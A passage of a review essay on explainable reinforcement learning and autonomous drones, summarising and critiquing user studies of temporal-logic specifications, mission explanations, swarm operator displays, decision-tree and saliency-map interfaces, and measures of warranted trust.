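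Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged most of those that allowed blue to lose, which is a dangerous kind of mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Despite this result, people may still be able to read a drawn rule, because the experiment tested only whether they could check what it guarantees. To predict what the inspection drone will do at 25% charge, an operator follows one branch of its tree to "return". To check whether the tree guarantees a safe return, the operator has to consider every combination of charge, distance and wind. On the easier task of predicting the next action, most people who saw Liu and colleagues' labelled policy graph answered correctly.

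Judging a single run also seems easier than judging all possible runs. In a quiz from *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), for example, participants judge whether a sequence of colours satisfies "at some point red, and at some point green". Siu and colleagues reanalysed answers to similar questions from an earlier experiment and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But the earlier participants already knew temporal logic and had only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is loose.

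### Would drawing examples help?

Siu and four new co-authors tested a remedy in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). They asked 55 people to judge specifications for a similar game, this time only as valid or invalid. The specifications used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols. Two groups had to support each answer by drawing paths that satisfied the specification. They drew three winning paths to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

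| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the drawing groups took about twice as long. The figures exclude eight people who gave up. All three groups beat the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider such accuracy unacceptable for most real uses. The overall 65% is not evidence of an improvement on the earlier 45%, because a guess is more likely to be right with two possible answers than with three.

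The drawings help explain the errors. When people wrongly approved an invalid specification, the paths they drew were more likely to satisfy it than when they correctly rejected one. They could follow the rule but had not found a path that followed it and still lost. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could find such revealing cases and show them to the person checking. Existing tools do parts of this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), on dangerous traffic situations for automated driving, describes STL Debugger, which plots example behaviours of a formula so that its writer can see where the formula differs from what they intended. The evidence that it helps comes from the developers' own experience of writing formulas with it.

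*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that does not require people to work with formulas. They label example runs and answer questions in plain language, and the software infers the formula from their answers. A study with human users is still future work.

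## Drone missions explained on maps and operator screens

The capture-the-flag participants had to check a rule against every possible plan. Operators often face a narrower question, such as which of two drones to send on a delivery. COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation), a project in the explainable-AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, centred on this choice. Its users pick the better of two imperfect AI-controlled drones in simulated missions to carry supplies to field units in the mountains.

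### "What", "why" and "where"

*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes three kinds of explanation. A "what" explanation compares in text what two drones do on a mission. A "why" explanation traces the difference to the drones' competencies, which the researchers determined by experimenting with *counterfactuals*, or altered versions of a situation. A "where" explanation highlights risks on a map, including obstacles the user may have overlooked.

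In this invented mission, a unit is waiting beyond a ridge, beside a pine wood:

| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| What | Drone A crosses the ridge and drops the package from 100 m. Drone B follows the valley and drops it from 20 m, so it lands closer to the unit. |
| Why | Drone B can fly low among trees and drone A can't. |
| Where | The map highlights the pine wood beside the drop point, where a package falling from 100 m could get stuck. |

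Removing the trees from the simulation and sending drone A again could test the "why" explanation. If the drone now comes down to 20 m, the trees were keeping it high. If it still drops the package from 100 m, something else is keeping it high.

The "why" explanation is the only one of the three that also applies to other missions, but it doesn't show the drone's strategy. A user may know that drone B can fly among trees without knowing whether it will do so when there is an easier way.

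COGLE's risk map highlights dangers to the flight, whereas the map that SESAME draws for aircraft highlights distances that supposedly influenced the decision. COGLE may highlight a peak that had no influence on the drone's decision, and the user then has even more reason to look at it.

### What an RL agent has failed to learn

Members of the COGLE team also looked for missing competencies in RL agents that played games. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues trained an agent on a small StarCraft II task with two beacons. Reaching the orange beacon earns a high reward, reaching the green one earns a low reward, and the round ends when the agent touches either. The agent always headed straight for the orange beacon. This worked unless the green beacon was in the way, in which case the agent ran into it, whereas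 a competent player would have gone around it.

The team compared the agent with a *cognitive model*, a program based on a theory of how people remember and decide. The model stored samples of the neural network's internal activity, each with an expert's description of the situation and the action an expert would take. At each new step, it found the stored sample with the most similar activity and predicted the action stored with it.

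| Beacons on the map | Agent's actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Green only | 99.95% |
| Orange only | 89.39% |
| Both, orange reachable in a straight line | 49.04% |
| Both, green in the way | 36.04% |

The low scores suggest that the network's activity is much the same whether or not the green beacon is in the way, so the expert's distinction doesn't fit the agent. When the team grouped the network's activity by similarity, it found three kinds of situation instead of the expert's four. The useful explanation for an operator would be that the agent doesn't take account of a beacon in its path.

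*Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) uses a cognitive model as a surrogate for an RL agent. The agent has to reach a target guarded by a predator on a 10-by-10 grid. A good strategy is to stop two steps from the predator, which lures it away from the target, and then dodge around it.

The surrogate stores memories of the agent's past moves and weights each memory by how well it matches the current situation. It calculates the weights with the same formula that turns the numbers in SESAME's leaves into probabilities. The predicted probability of an action is the total weight of the memories in which the agent took it. If the agent waited in two memories with weights of 67% and 24% and moved left in a third with a weight of 9%, the surrogate predicts a 91% probability of waiting.

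With memories from 500 recorded games, the surrogate predicted about 85% of the agent's moves. When the surrogate played the game itself, it reached the target 94% of the time, compared with 100% for the agent. Some mismatches are harmless, because moving left then down leads to the same square as moving down then left.

Mitsopoulos and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature affected the surrogate's prediction. In their example, the direction of the target mattered most one step before the agent stopped. When it stopped, the distance to the predator had far more influence. A person who knows the game could recognise the trick from this change.

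These agents show that the team worked on explaining RL, but not that RL trained the delivery drones. COGLE's user study is therefore evidence about how people choose between autonomous drones, regardless of how the drones got their skills.

### Explaining after the decision or before it

In its programme, DARPA envisaged that operators would read explanations in a review after a mission and use them to decide which tasks to delegate in future. COGLE's user study tested whether people could learn from explanations in this way to pick the better drone by themselves. Participants chose a drone first and received the explanations afterwards.

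The effect was small, and participants did not learn to judge the many success factors in complex missions as well as the AI pilots did. Stefik and colleagues point to the task's combinatorial nature. Terrain, flight decisions and mission goals all affect the risk, and a lesson about one may not hold when the others change. For example, knowing that drone A struggles with trees is not enough to tell which drone is better when there are trees at the drop point and strong winds in the valley. If six yes-or-no factors matter, there are 64 kinds of mission, and a person who reviews 12 missions sees fewer than a fifth of them.

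Stefik and colleagues therefore suggest giving the explanation before the decision. Users could then compare the explanation with the map at hand and decide whether to trust the AI's choice, without having to carry lessons from one mission to the next.

This would also change what a good score means. Suppose the AI recommends the better drone in 80% of missions. A user who always accepts the recommendation scores 80% without understanding anything. A user who rejects half of the bad recommendations and accepts all the good ones scores 90%. A fair test would have to include bad recommendations and show the same explanations to one group before the decision and to another group after it.

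*Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) presents a related kind of advance information for a simulated fixed-wing drone that does use RL. A neural network trained on recorded flights predicts how each action will change the drone's state. The drone uses these predictions to compare possible action sequences, takes the first action of the best one and then plans again. Its reward comes mainly from passing within 25 m of each of six targets, with much smaller terms for saving battery and staying off the ground.

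Before the mission, the software simulates 25 flights of 60 seconds each. It then rates its confidence that the drone will achieve whatever result the operator asks about.

| | Calm | Wind of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average battery left | 52% | 27% |
| Average time to first target | 17 s | 16 s |
| Average number of targets visited | 3 | 2.5 |
| At least 40% battery left? | very good | very bad |
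| First target within 20 seconds? | very good | very good |
| At least three targets? | very good | even chance |
| At least four targets? | very bad | very bad |

These ratings would help an operator decide whether to launch in the wind, but they don't explain the drone's strategy or show where the danger is. They could also miss rare accidents. If the drone crashed in one flight out of 50, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no crash in the 25 simulated flights.

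Conlon and colleagues did not test the ratings with people. They cite earlier experiments in which such reports helped people decide which tasks to give simulated delivery vehicles, and similar findings for ground robots that plan without learning. These findings indirectly support informing people before they decide, but they do not test COGLE's proposal, because a confidence rating gives the likely result without the reasons.

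Advance information can also go out of date during the flight, for instance when the wind picks up. The 25 simulations took 47 seconds on average, so a new assessment would arrive when most of a 60-second mission was over. A fixed-wing drone can't stop and wait for it as a ground robot can.

### Four drones on one screen

An operator supervising several drones in flight has even less time for explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this problem in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using DroneResponse, a system for emergency searches. Its drones switch between modes, such as searching for a person and tracking one, when specified conditions hold. They did not learn their behaviour through RL, though image-recognition software detects people and bad weather. The researchers simulated the flights and used recorded video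 as the drones' camera views.

The screen shows the drones on a map, with their camera views and status in a panel at the side. In the first design, when a drone changed its behaviour, a box opened showing the event, the drone's response, the reason, and details such as its new speed and altitude. Twenty-six students familiar with drones watched recordings of this design. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or verify them all.

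The researchers then made four changes:

- A short pop-up beside the drone on the map pairs the event with the response, such as mist and flying lower and slower.
- The larger box now includes the video frames that led to the decision, so that the operator can check it without searching the screen.
- The larger box opens only when the drone's confidence in its decision is low. Otherwise, a coloured border in the side panel shows that the drone is acting on its own.
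- When a drone needs a person to take over, a controller icon and the words "Needs Manual control" blink.

They tested the new design with 78 online workers who had no drone experience and seven people who did, including licensed pilots and developers. The workers each watched one recorded mission of about 90 seconds, and the experienced group watched all five. The video froze after a drone had explained itself, and the participants answered questions about what was happening. These are the workers' results:

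| Mission | Explanation | Aware of all drone actions | Mission facts correct | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drone tracks an object it has mistaken for a person | brief | 87.5% | 23% | 66 |
| One drone correctly detects mist | brief | 100% | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| One drone finds a person, another wrongly reports mist | brief | 64% | 39.5% | 86 |
| One drone finds a person, another wrongly reports mist | detailed | 48% | 32% | 84.5 |
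| One drone asks for help after a failure, another changes its route | detailed | 70% | 49% | 74 |

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude from the third and fourth missions that detailed explanations made people less aware of the situation. The evidence is weak because, with about 16 workers per mission, the gap between 64% and 48% amounts to two or three people and could easily be chance. The brief explanations did not lower the workload.

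The workers' comments suggest that the detail competed for their attention. Seven comments on the detailed version mentioned having to choose what to look at, compared with none on the brief version. Only a quarter of the workers who saw the detailed version noticed that the drone had switched from searching to tracking, although the box included such changes.

The number of simultaneous events seems to matter more than the length of the explanations. With brief explanations, everyone understood the single drone in the mist, but only 64% understood both drones in the third mission. The most common complaint across all missions was that things happened too fast. One experienced participant had time to read the details for only one drone. The fifth mission also had two events and detailed explanations, yet it caused less workload than the third and fourth. In the fifth mission, participants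 didn't have to look back and forth between the map and the videos to find out what was going on, and neither drone made a mistake.

### When the drone is wrong

In the first mission, most of the workers knew the drone was tracking something, but on average they got only 23% of the facts about the mission right. Experience did little to prevent mistakes, as five of the seven experienced participants believed there was a person in the picture. In the third mission, six of the seven knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed the mist report was false.

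Agrawal and Cleland-Huang call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and overlook evidence against it. They conclude that the explanations made the bias worse, but the study can't establish this because no group watched the missions without explanations. The results do show that people don't reliably notice a mistake even when an explanation appears next to a live video.

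One reason is that people had trouble checking the videos. In the first mission, 81% of the workers looked at the video or wanted to, but workers commented ten times that objects in it were hard to recognise. When two drones reported events, only about 20% of the workers looked at both videos.

Here too, the rule for opening the larger box can hide the evidence an operator needs to catch a confident mistake, although it saves attention when the drone is right. In the first mission, the drone was confident that it had found a person, so the box with the video frames stayed closed. Hidden evidence is also a problem for COGLE's proposal, since an explanation before the decision helps only if the user can tell when to reject it.

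The blinking request for help worked better. All but one of the experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken control. This task was easier, because the drone reported the problem and the participants didn't have to discover it.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend choosing the amount of detail by the possible consequences of an action as well as by the drone's confidence. Starting to track a possible victim would then get a fuller explanation than slowing down in mist. They also recommend at most four pieces of information per explanation, because participants correctly reported about four details on average, however many events there were. This limit is only a rough guide, since the participants watched short recordings and could not control anything. *A Decentralized Multilevel Agent Based Explainable Model for Fleet Management* (2022) proposes also reducing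 the load by combining the explanations from a fleet of drones according to what the user wants to know. Three drones that slow down in the same mist could then share one message.

### From programmed drones to learned ones

The limits on attention should apply to RL-trained drones too, because they depend on the operator and the screen. They support the docking team's decision to give seafarers a reduced display. They also suggest that diagrams of how a team shares its tasks are better suited to planning or review than to use when two drones need attention at once.

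The content of the explanations is harder to carry over to systems driven by reinforcement learning. DroneResponse can report the condition that made a drone change its behaviour because that condition is part of the program. In the first mission, the explanation correctly described the drone's behaviour, since the drone was following something it had identified as a person. That identification was wrong, and a clear enough video would have shown the error.

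For an RL policy, the reason shown on the screen would often come from a surrogate model, which can misrepresent the policy. Video can't reveal that error. If a drone turns back because its battery is low but the surrogate attributes the turn to mist, video of real mist would seem to confirm the wrong explanation.

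## What people without machine-learning training gain from visual explanations

The search-drone operators had only seconds to read each explanation. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) introduced PolicyExplainer, an interface that gives users more time. People who don't know RL can browse a policy and click to ask questions about it.

### Asking "why", "why not" and "when"

PolicyExplainer draws the policy as a map with one dot per state. Similar states lie close together, and the colour of a dot shows which action the agent takes there. A list beside the map ranks states by how much the choice of action matters:

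$$C(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)$$

The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards, and $|A|$ is the number of actions. Suppose the inspection drone is in clear air with a full battery, and its Q-values are 60 for "continue", 56 for "avoid" and 55 for "return". The highest value is only 3 above the average. With a low battery, the values might be −40, −38 and 12. The highest is then 34 above the average, so this state ranks much higher on the list.

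When a user selects a state, the interface shows the state's features, the Q-value of each action and the path the agent would take from there. The user clicks the agent's chosen action to ask why the agent chose it, drags from it to another action to ask why the agent didn't choose that one instead, and clicks an action's icon to ask when the agent takes it.

The answers come from a decision tree distilled from the policy. For the drone's small tree, they would look like this:

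| Question | How the software finds the answer | Answer for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Why avoid, at 45% charge and 3 m? | Follows the state's path through the tree | Charge is at least 30% and the obstacle is closer than 5 m |
| Why not continue? | Finds the most similar state where the agent continues, and shows both rules | It continues if the obstacle is at least 5 m away |
| When does it return? | Takes up to three leaves for that action, those with the most states | When charge is below 30% |

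The software draws each rule as a coloured line through a row of boxes, one per feature. For a "why not" question, it draws two lines so the user can see where the rules differ. A small pie chart shows how many states the explanation covers.

On small tasks with 500 to 10,368 states, Mishra and colleagues got each tree to match its policy in at least 99% of states by training it on every state and letting it memorise them. A docking vessel's measurements vary continuously, so no recording could contain all its states, and a tree that memorised the recording might match the policy less often in states outside it.

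In one of the tasks, a robot called StackBot can carry two boxes, but its training has left it carrying only one at a time. If a user asks why it moved east instead of picking up the second box, the answer shows that it picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. A supervisor could use this rule to predict what the robot will do. However, the rule doesn't show whether the habit is deliberate caution or a fault in training, which the supervisor would need to know before correcting it.

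### Ten students and three HIV researchers

Mishra and colleagues compared these pictures with text produced by Hayes and Shah's method, the one that also answers questions from policy graphs. Ten computer science graduate students used both versions on a simulated taxi task. Some knew machine learning, but all had little or no experience of RL. Each student studied nine explanations per version and told the experimenter when they had understood. These are the average times:

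| Question | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
| Why not | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| When | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |

The text times leave out several attempts that students abandoned, so they understate the difficulty. When students finished, they interpreted the explanation correctly.

The ratings favored the pictures over the text almost without exception. Comparing every rating of the pictures with every rating of the text gives 100 pairs. The pictures did better in all 100 for understanding and mental effort, and in the equivalent of 98 for trust, counting each tie as half a pair.

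But the two versions differed in content as well as format. The text listed every condition under which the agent would act, while the pictures showed one rule or the three most common ones. A short sentence such as "it returns when charge is below 30%" might have worked as well as the picture. The students also explained what the display meant, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do in a new situation.

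Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines then explored a policy that recommends drugs for simulated patients. They resemble operators more than the students do, because they know the task but not RL. They found the interface easy to use and interpreted its explanations correctly, although a visualisation specialist operated it for them. Two said asking questions helped them think through other options. One wanted confidence values instead of Q-values, and another wanted more notes on the charts for people without a computing background.

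One researcher saw clusters on the map and concluded that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. The map supports that conclusion, but an agent could also consistently give similar patients the wrong drugs.

### Reading a tree while working beside a robot

People who understand a decision tree when they have time to study it may still lose time by reading it during a task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the video game Minecraft. A person and a simulated robot work together on a house made from 89 objects. The robot gathers materials and makes tools, but only the person can build. The robot chooses its actions with small decision trees, which the researchers wrote by hand to stand in for trees that a learning method might produce. The trees on the screen therefore match the robot's rules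 exactly.

In one experiment, 48 people watched recorded games with no explanation, with a short status phrase such as "Craft Axe", or with the robot's trees. Every two minutes, the researchers paused the recording and asked questions about three levels of awareness:

| Level | Example of a question | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the situation | What is the robot doing now? | Neither explanation |
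| Understanding the robot's decisions | Does it take the wood in the chest into account? | Both, the trees more than the phrase |
| Predicting the robot | What will it do next? | The trees |

A different group of 30 people then built the house with the robot, once under each condition. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the researchers checked that they could read the trees. The participants had first built the house alone, and their times fell into two clusters. Paleja and colleagues called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices, referring to their skill at the game rather than any training in machine learning.

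Novices finished sooner with the status phrase than with the trees or with no explanation. The trees did not make them faster than having no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the screen showed both of the robot's trees (one for guessing what the person was doing and one for choosing an action) than when it showed only the second.

Reading pays off only if the time it saves exceeds the time it takes. These invented figures produce the same pattern, assuming that a useful explanation saves 20 seconds:

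| Reader | Explanation | Chance that it is useful | Average saving | Reading time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | phrase | 40% | 8 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| Novice | tree | 50% | 10 s | 10 s | 0 s |
| Expert | phrase | 5% | 1 s | 2 s | −1 s |
| Expert | tree | 10% | 2 s | 10 s | −8 s |

An expert who already expects the robot to fetch wood learns little from a decision tree that confirms it. Paleja and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that they had tuned the robot to be cooperative. Even experts might have found the tree worth reading if the robot had sometimes done the wrong thing. The researchers also split participants into novices and experts after seeing the building times, so the split needs confirmation in a new sample.

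Operators resemble the experts in this study because they know the task well. A tree may be more useful to them before or after a mission than during it.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) at Oregon State University compared kinds of display and found that none was clearly best. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, they built a simple game in which an RL-trained tank must attack one of four objects at each turn. They recruited 124 students, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. One group saw only the game. The others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both.

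*Saliency maps* are heat maps of what affects the agent's predictions. The software changed one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and coloured the object more brightly when the predicted reward changed more. *Reward bars* show the agent's predictions for each kind of reward separately, using the same reward decomposition as the air-combat maps.

At each of 14 decisions, the students predicted which object the tank would attack. They saw its choice and the explanation only after predicting, so the test measured whether earlier explanations had taught them anything. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

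Students who saw both reward bars and saliency maps gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Each display also seemed to help students notice different things. The network predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when the tank was attacking an enemy, because the tank had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Eight students noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. Fifteen noticed that the tank behaved differently when it was close to destruction, and ten of them had seen saliency maps. That is weaker evidence, since about half of all the students saw those maps.

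No group was consistently best at predicting the tank's choices, and nobody improved over the 14 decisions. In four of them, at least 75% of the students without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. When the tank made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the students with both displays did worst and those with neither did best. One student without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the weakest enemy, while some of those with both displays tried to weigh everything they had seen.

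The students with both displays also ran out of time in 17 cases, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They needed more extra time than the sum of what each display added alone. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), likewise found that people predicted what a Pac-Man agent would do no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots.

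*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* describes how Dodge, Anderson and colleagues then changed the way people used the explanations. They adapted the US Army's after-action review for a game based on StarCraft II. Before watching some rounds, participants write down what they think should happen. Afterwards they describe what did happen, explain why, and suggest how the agent should change.

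In a comparison of people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI, those who followed this procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, while the others filed 6.3. The people who followed it also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Both groups saw the same visual explanations, so the difference came from the procedure. The procedure takes time, so it suits training and review better than a live mission.

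### Following a tree whose features have no meaning

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) tests comprehension and trust separately. Its method distils video-game policies into decision trees. For Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which the tree's nodes then test. A node might test whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents, whereas PolicyExplainer's boxes have names such as "passenger location".

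Fifty people used the tree and the feature values for four game states to work out which action the tree would output in each, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but the study design can provide little evidence about either.

A person can follow the tree's branches correctly without knowing anything about ghosts or mazes. The correct answer was also the tree's action, not the original policy's, and the tree and policy can differ a lot. In a simulated Moon landing, one tree matched its policy in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of the policy's reward. Someone could predict that tree's actions perfectly, and rightly distrust it to land the craft, without learning whether the original policy lands safely.

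The questions don't fit the published tree either. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, most of them in the thousands, but the tree's top node tests feature 13. They may belong to an earlier version of the tree. The study also doesn't compare the tree with another explanation, so even perfect answers would not show that the tree helped.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An explanation can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Studies of these displays measure at least four different outcomes:

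| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of satisfaction, or a choice between displays |
| Feeling that one understands | Ratings of one's own understanding or confidence |
| Predicting the agent | Share of its actions that people predict correctly in new situations |
| Trusting it only when it deserves trust | How much more often people rely on it when it is right than when it is wrong |

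The Minecraft experiment shows that people's ratings of a robot can differ from how well they work with it. The 30 builders believed they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program. They still rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations, and they felt closer to it. Those who saw only the tree for choosing an action also trusted it more. The trees had improved people's predictions in the earlier experiment, but here the experts worked more slowly with explanations. The workload ratings showed no significant difference, so they did not reveal this slowdown.

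The robot was equally reliable each time, so its reliability doesn't explain the higher trust. The increase may have been an improvement if people had trusted the robot too little before, but the study can't show whether it was, because it didn't record how often people relied on the robot when it was right and when it was wrong.

A suitable measure would be the difference between the two rates:

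$$D = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{agent right}) - P(\text{rely} \mid \text{agent wrong})$$

Here are three invented results for an agent that is right 80% of the time:

| Explanation | Relies when right | Relies when wrong | $D$ | Relies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 66% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 94% |
| Revealing | 90% | 30% | 60 points | 78% |

A questionnaire about trust would probably favour the persuasive explanation, since people rely on the agent most often when they are shown it. But they also accept nine in ten of the agent's mistakes. The revealing explanation is much safer, although it produces less trust overall.

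Researchers often treat more trust as a success in itself, although people who learn why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) commendably has separate hypotheses about trust, satisfaction, mental load and how well people diagnose an agent's failures, and tests them on 70 people recruited online. But it predicts that people who get explanations will trust the agent more as well as diagnose its failures better.

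The strategy game players who tested the causal graphs rated them 4.75 out of 5 for reliability and 4.00 for predictability, which Zhang and colleagues read as strong trust. Those ratings concern the graphs and don't show whether the players would notice when a graph or an agent was wrong. A better standard, from *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, is that explanations should teach people when to trust an agent and when to contest its decisions.

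People's preferences were also a poor guide to their accuracy with the Hasse diagrams, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy with the logical formulas. COGLE came closer to testing warranted trust because its users had to choose between two imperfect drones, but its explanations helped them only slightly.

### Teaching a policy by example

A designer can show people what the agent does and let them work out the rules, instead of drawing the rules for them. *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (Takagi, Tabalba and colleagues, 2024) condenses a recorded game into a short series of pictures. A neural network compresses every screen into a few numbers, so that similar screens get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups screens that are close in both appearance and time. For each group, the network turns the median numbers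 back into a picture, and the software links the pictures in order.

The interface shows condensed pictures as a strip and as a map on which similar pictures lie close together. Nine people from computer science, none of them RL experts, tried it on five Atari games. For each game, they watched a clip and used either the condensed pictures or full animations to decide which of six recordings it came from.

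Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the displays. Takagi and colleagues take this as a sign that the pictures keep the important information, but the test was too small to support that conclusion. Each display got only nine answers per game, so even nine correct answers against five would not have been significant. People could also match a clip to pictures by appearance, without learning how the agent decides.

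Most participants found the tool useful, and they used the strip more than the map. They liked being able to compare snapshots without waiting for an animation to repeat. Some found the map cluttered, and one said they had to make a mental leap to fill in the missing frames.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis posted online in August 2026, tests more directly whether people can learn a policy. Participants watch a simulated robot cross a small grid, and then predict its route on a new one. The robot always takes the route with the highest total reward, so each demonstration reveals something about what it values:

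$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{shown}} - \mu_{\text{other}}) \ge 0$$

Here $w$ lists the reward for each feature of a route, and $\mu$ counts how often each feature occurs. The formula means that the route shown must be worth at least as much as any alternative.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and crossing a muddy square adds an unknown penalty $m$. The robot takes a dry route of six steps instead of a four-step route with one muddy square, so 6 ≤ 4 + $m$ and $m$ is at least 2. On another grid, the robot takes a four-step route with one muddy square instead of a dry route of eight steps, so 4 + $m$ ≤ 8 and $m$ is at most 4. From these two demonstrations, a learner can tell that $m$ is between 2 and 4 and can predict many other routes.

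Narayan compared three ways of practising. One group only predicted routes, and another also explained its predictions. The third saw a wrong route that many people had chosen in earlier studies, explained the mistake and corrected it. Anyone who answered incorrectly then saw the right route. Of 39 participants, 30 came back for a second test about a day later.

The groups did not differ significantly in their scores on either test, how much they felt they had learned, or how taxing they found it. On average, the two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests, while the control group got worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the difference was not significant. Five of the 13 people who explained their predictions did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the trend may partly reflect who came back.

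The written explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, saying for example that a detour to a charging station wasn't worth the extra distance. These 15 generally predicted better than those who copied earlier routes or repeated the goal. However, only two people mainly copied routes, and good learners may simply be more likely to reason about costs.

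This kind of reasoning works because the robot's routes are optimal for its reward, but a trained neural network's routes may not be. An operator might infer from demonstrations that the inspection drone avoids headwinds to save its battery. If the drone had instead learned to choose its route by the time of day, the operator would mispredict where it flies.

A recording of the inspection drone shows how sharply it turns, how long it pauses in front of a branch and how close it comes, and nobody has to choose features or predicates first. A tree or policy graph leaves out most of this. But if a recording shows the drone turning back at 29% charge, in wind, on a particular afternoon, viewers can't tell which of these conditions made it turn back. A faithful tree gives the threshold, and a policy graph shows how often each outcome follows, including rare ones that a few clips would probably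 miss. Viewers can also overlook what a clip does show, as they did with the animations of the robots' rescue mission.

Designers could use a decision tree to choose which examples to show. For instance, they could show two flights in the same wind and at the same time of day, one in which the drone carries on at 31% charge and one in which it turns back at 29%.
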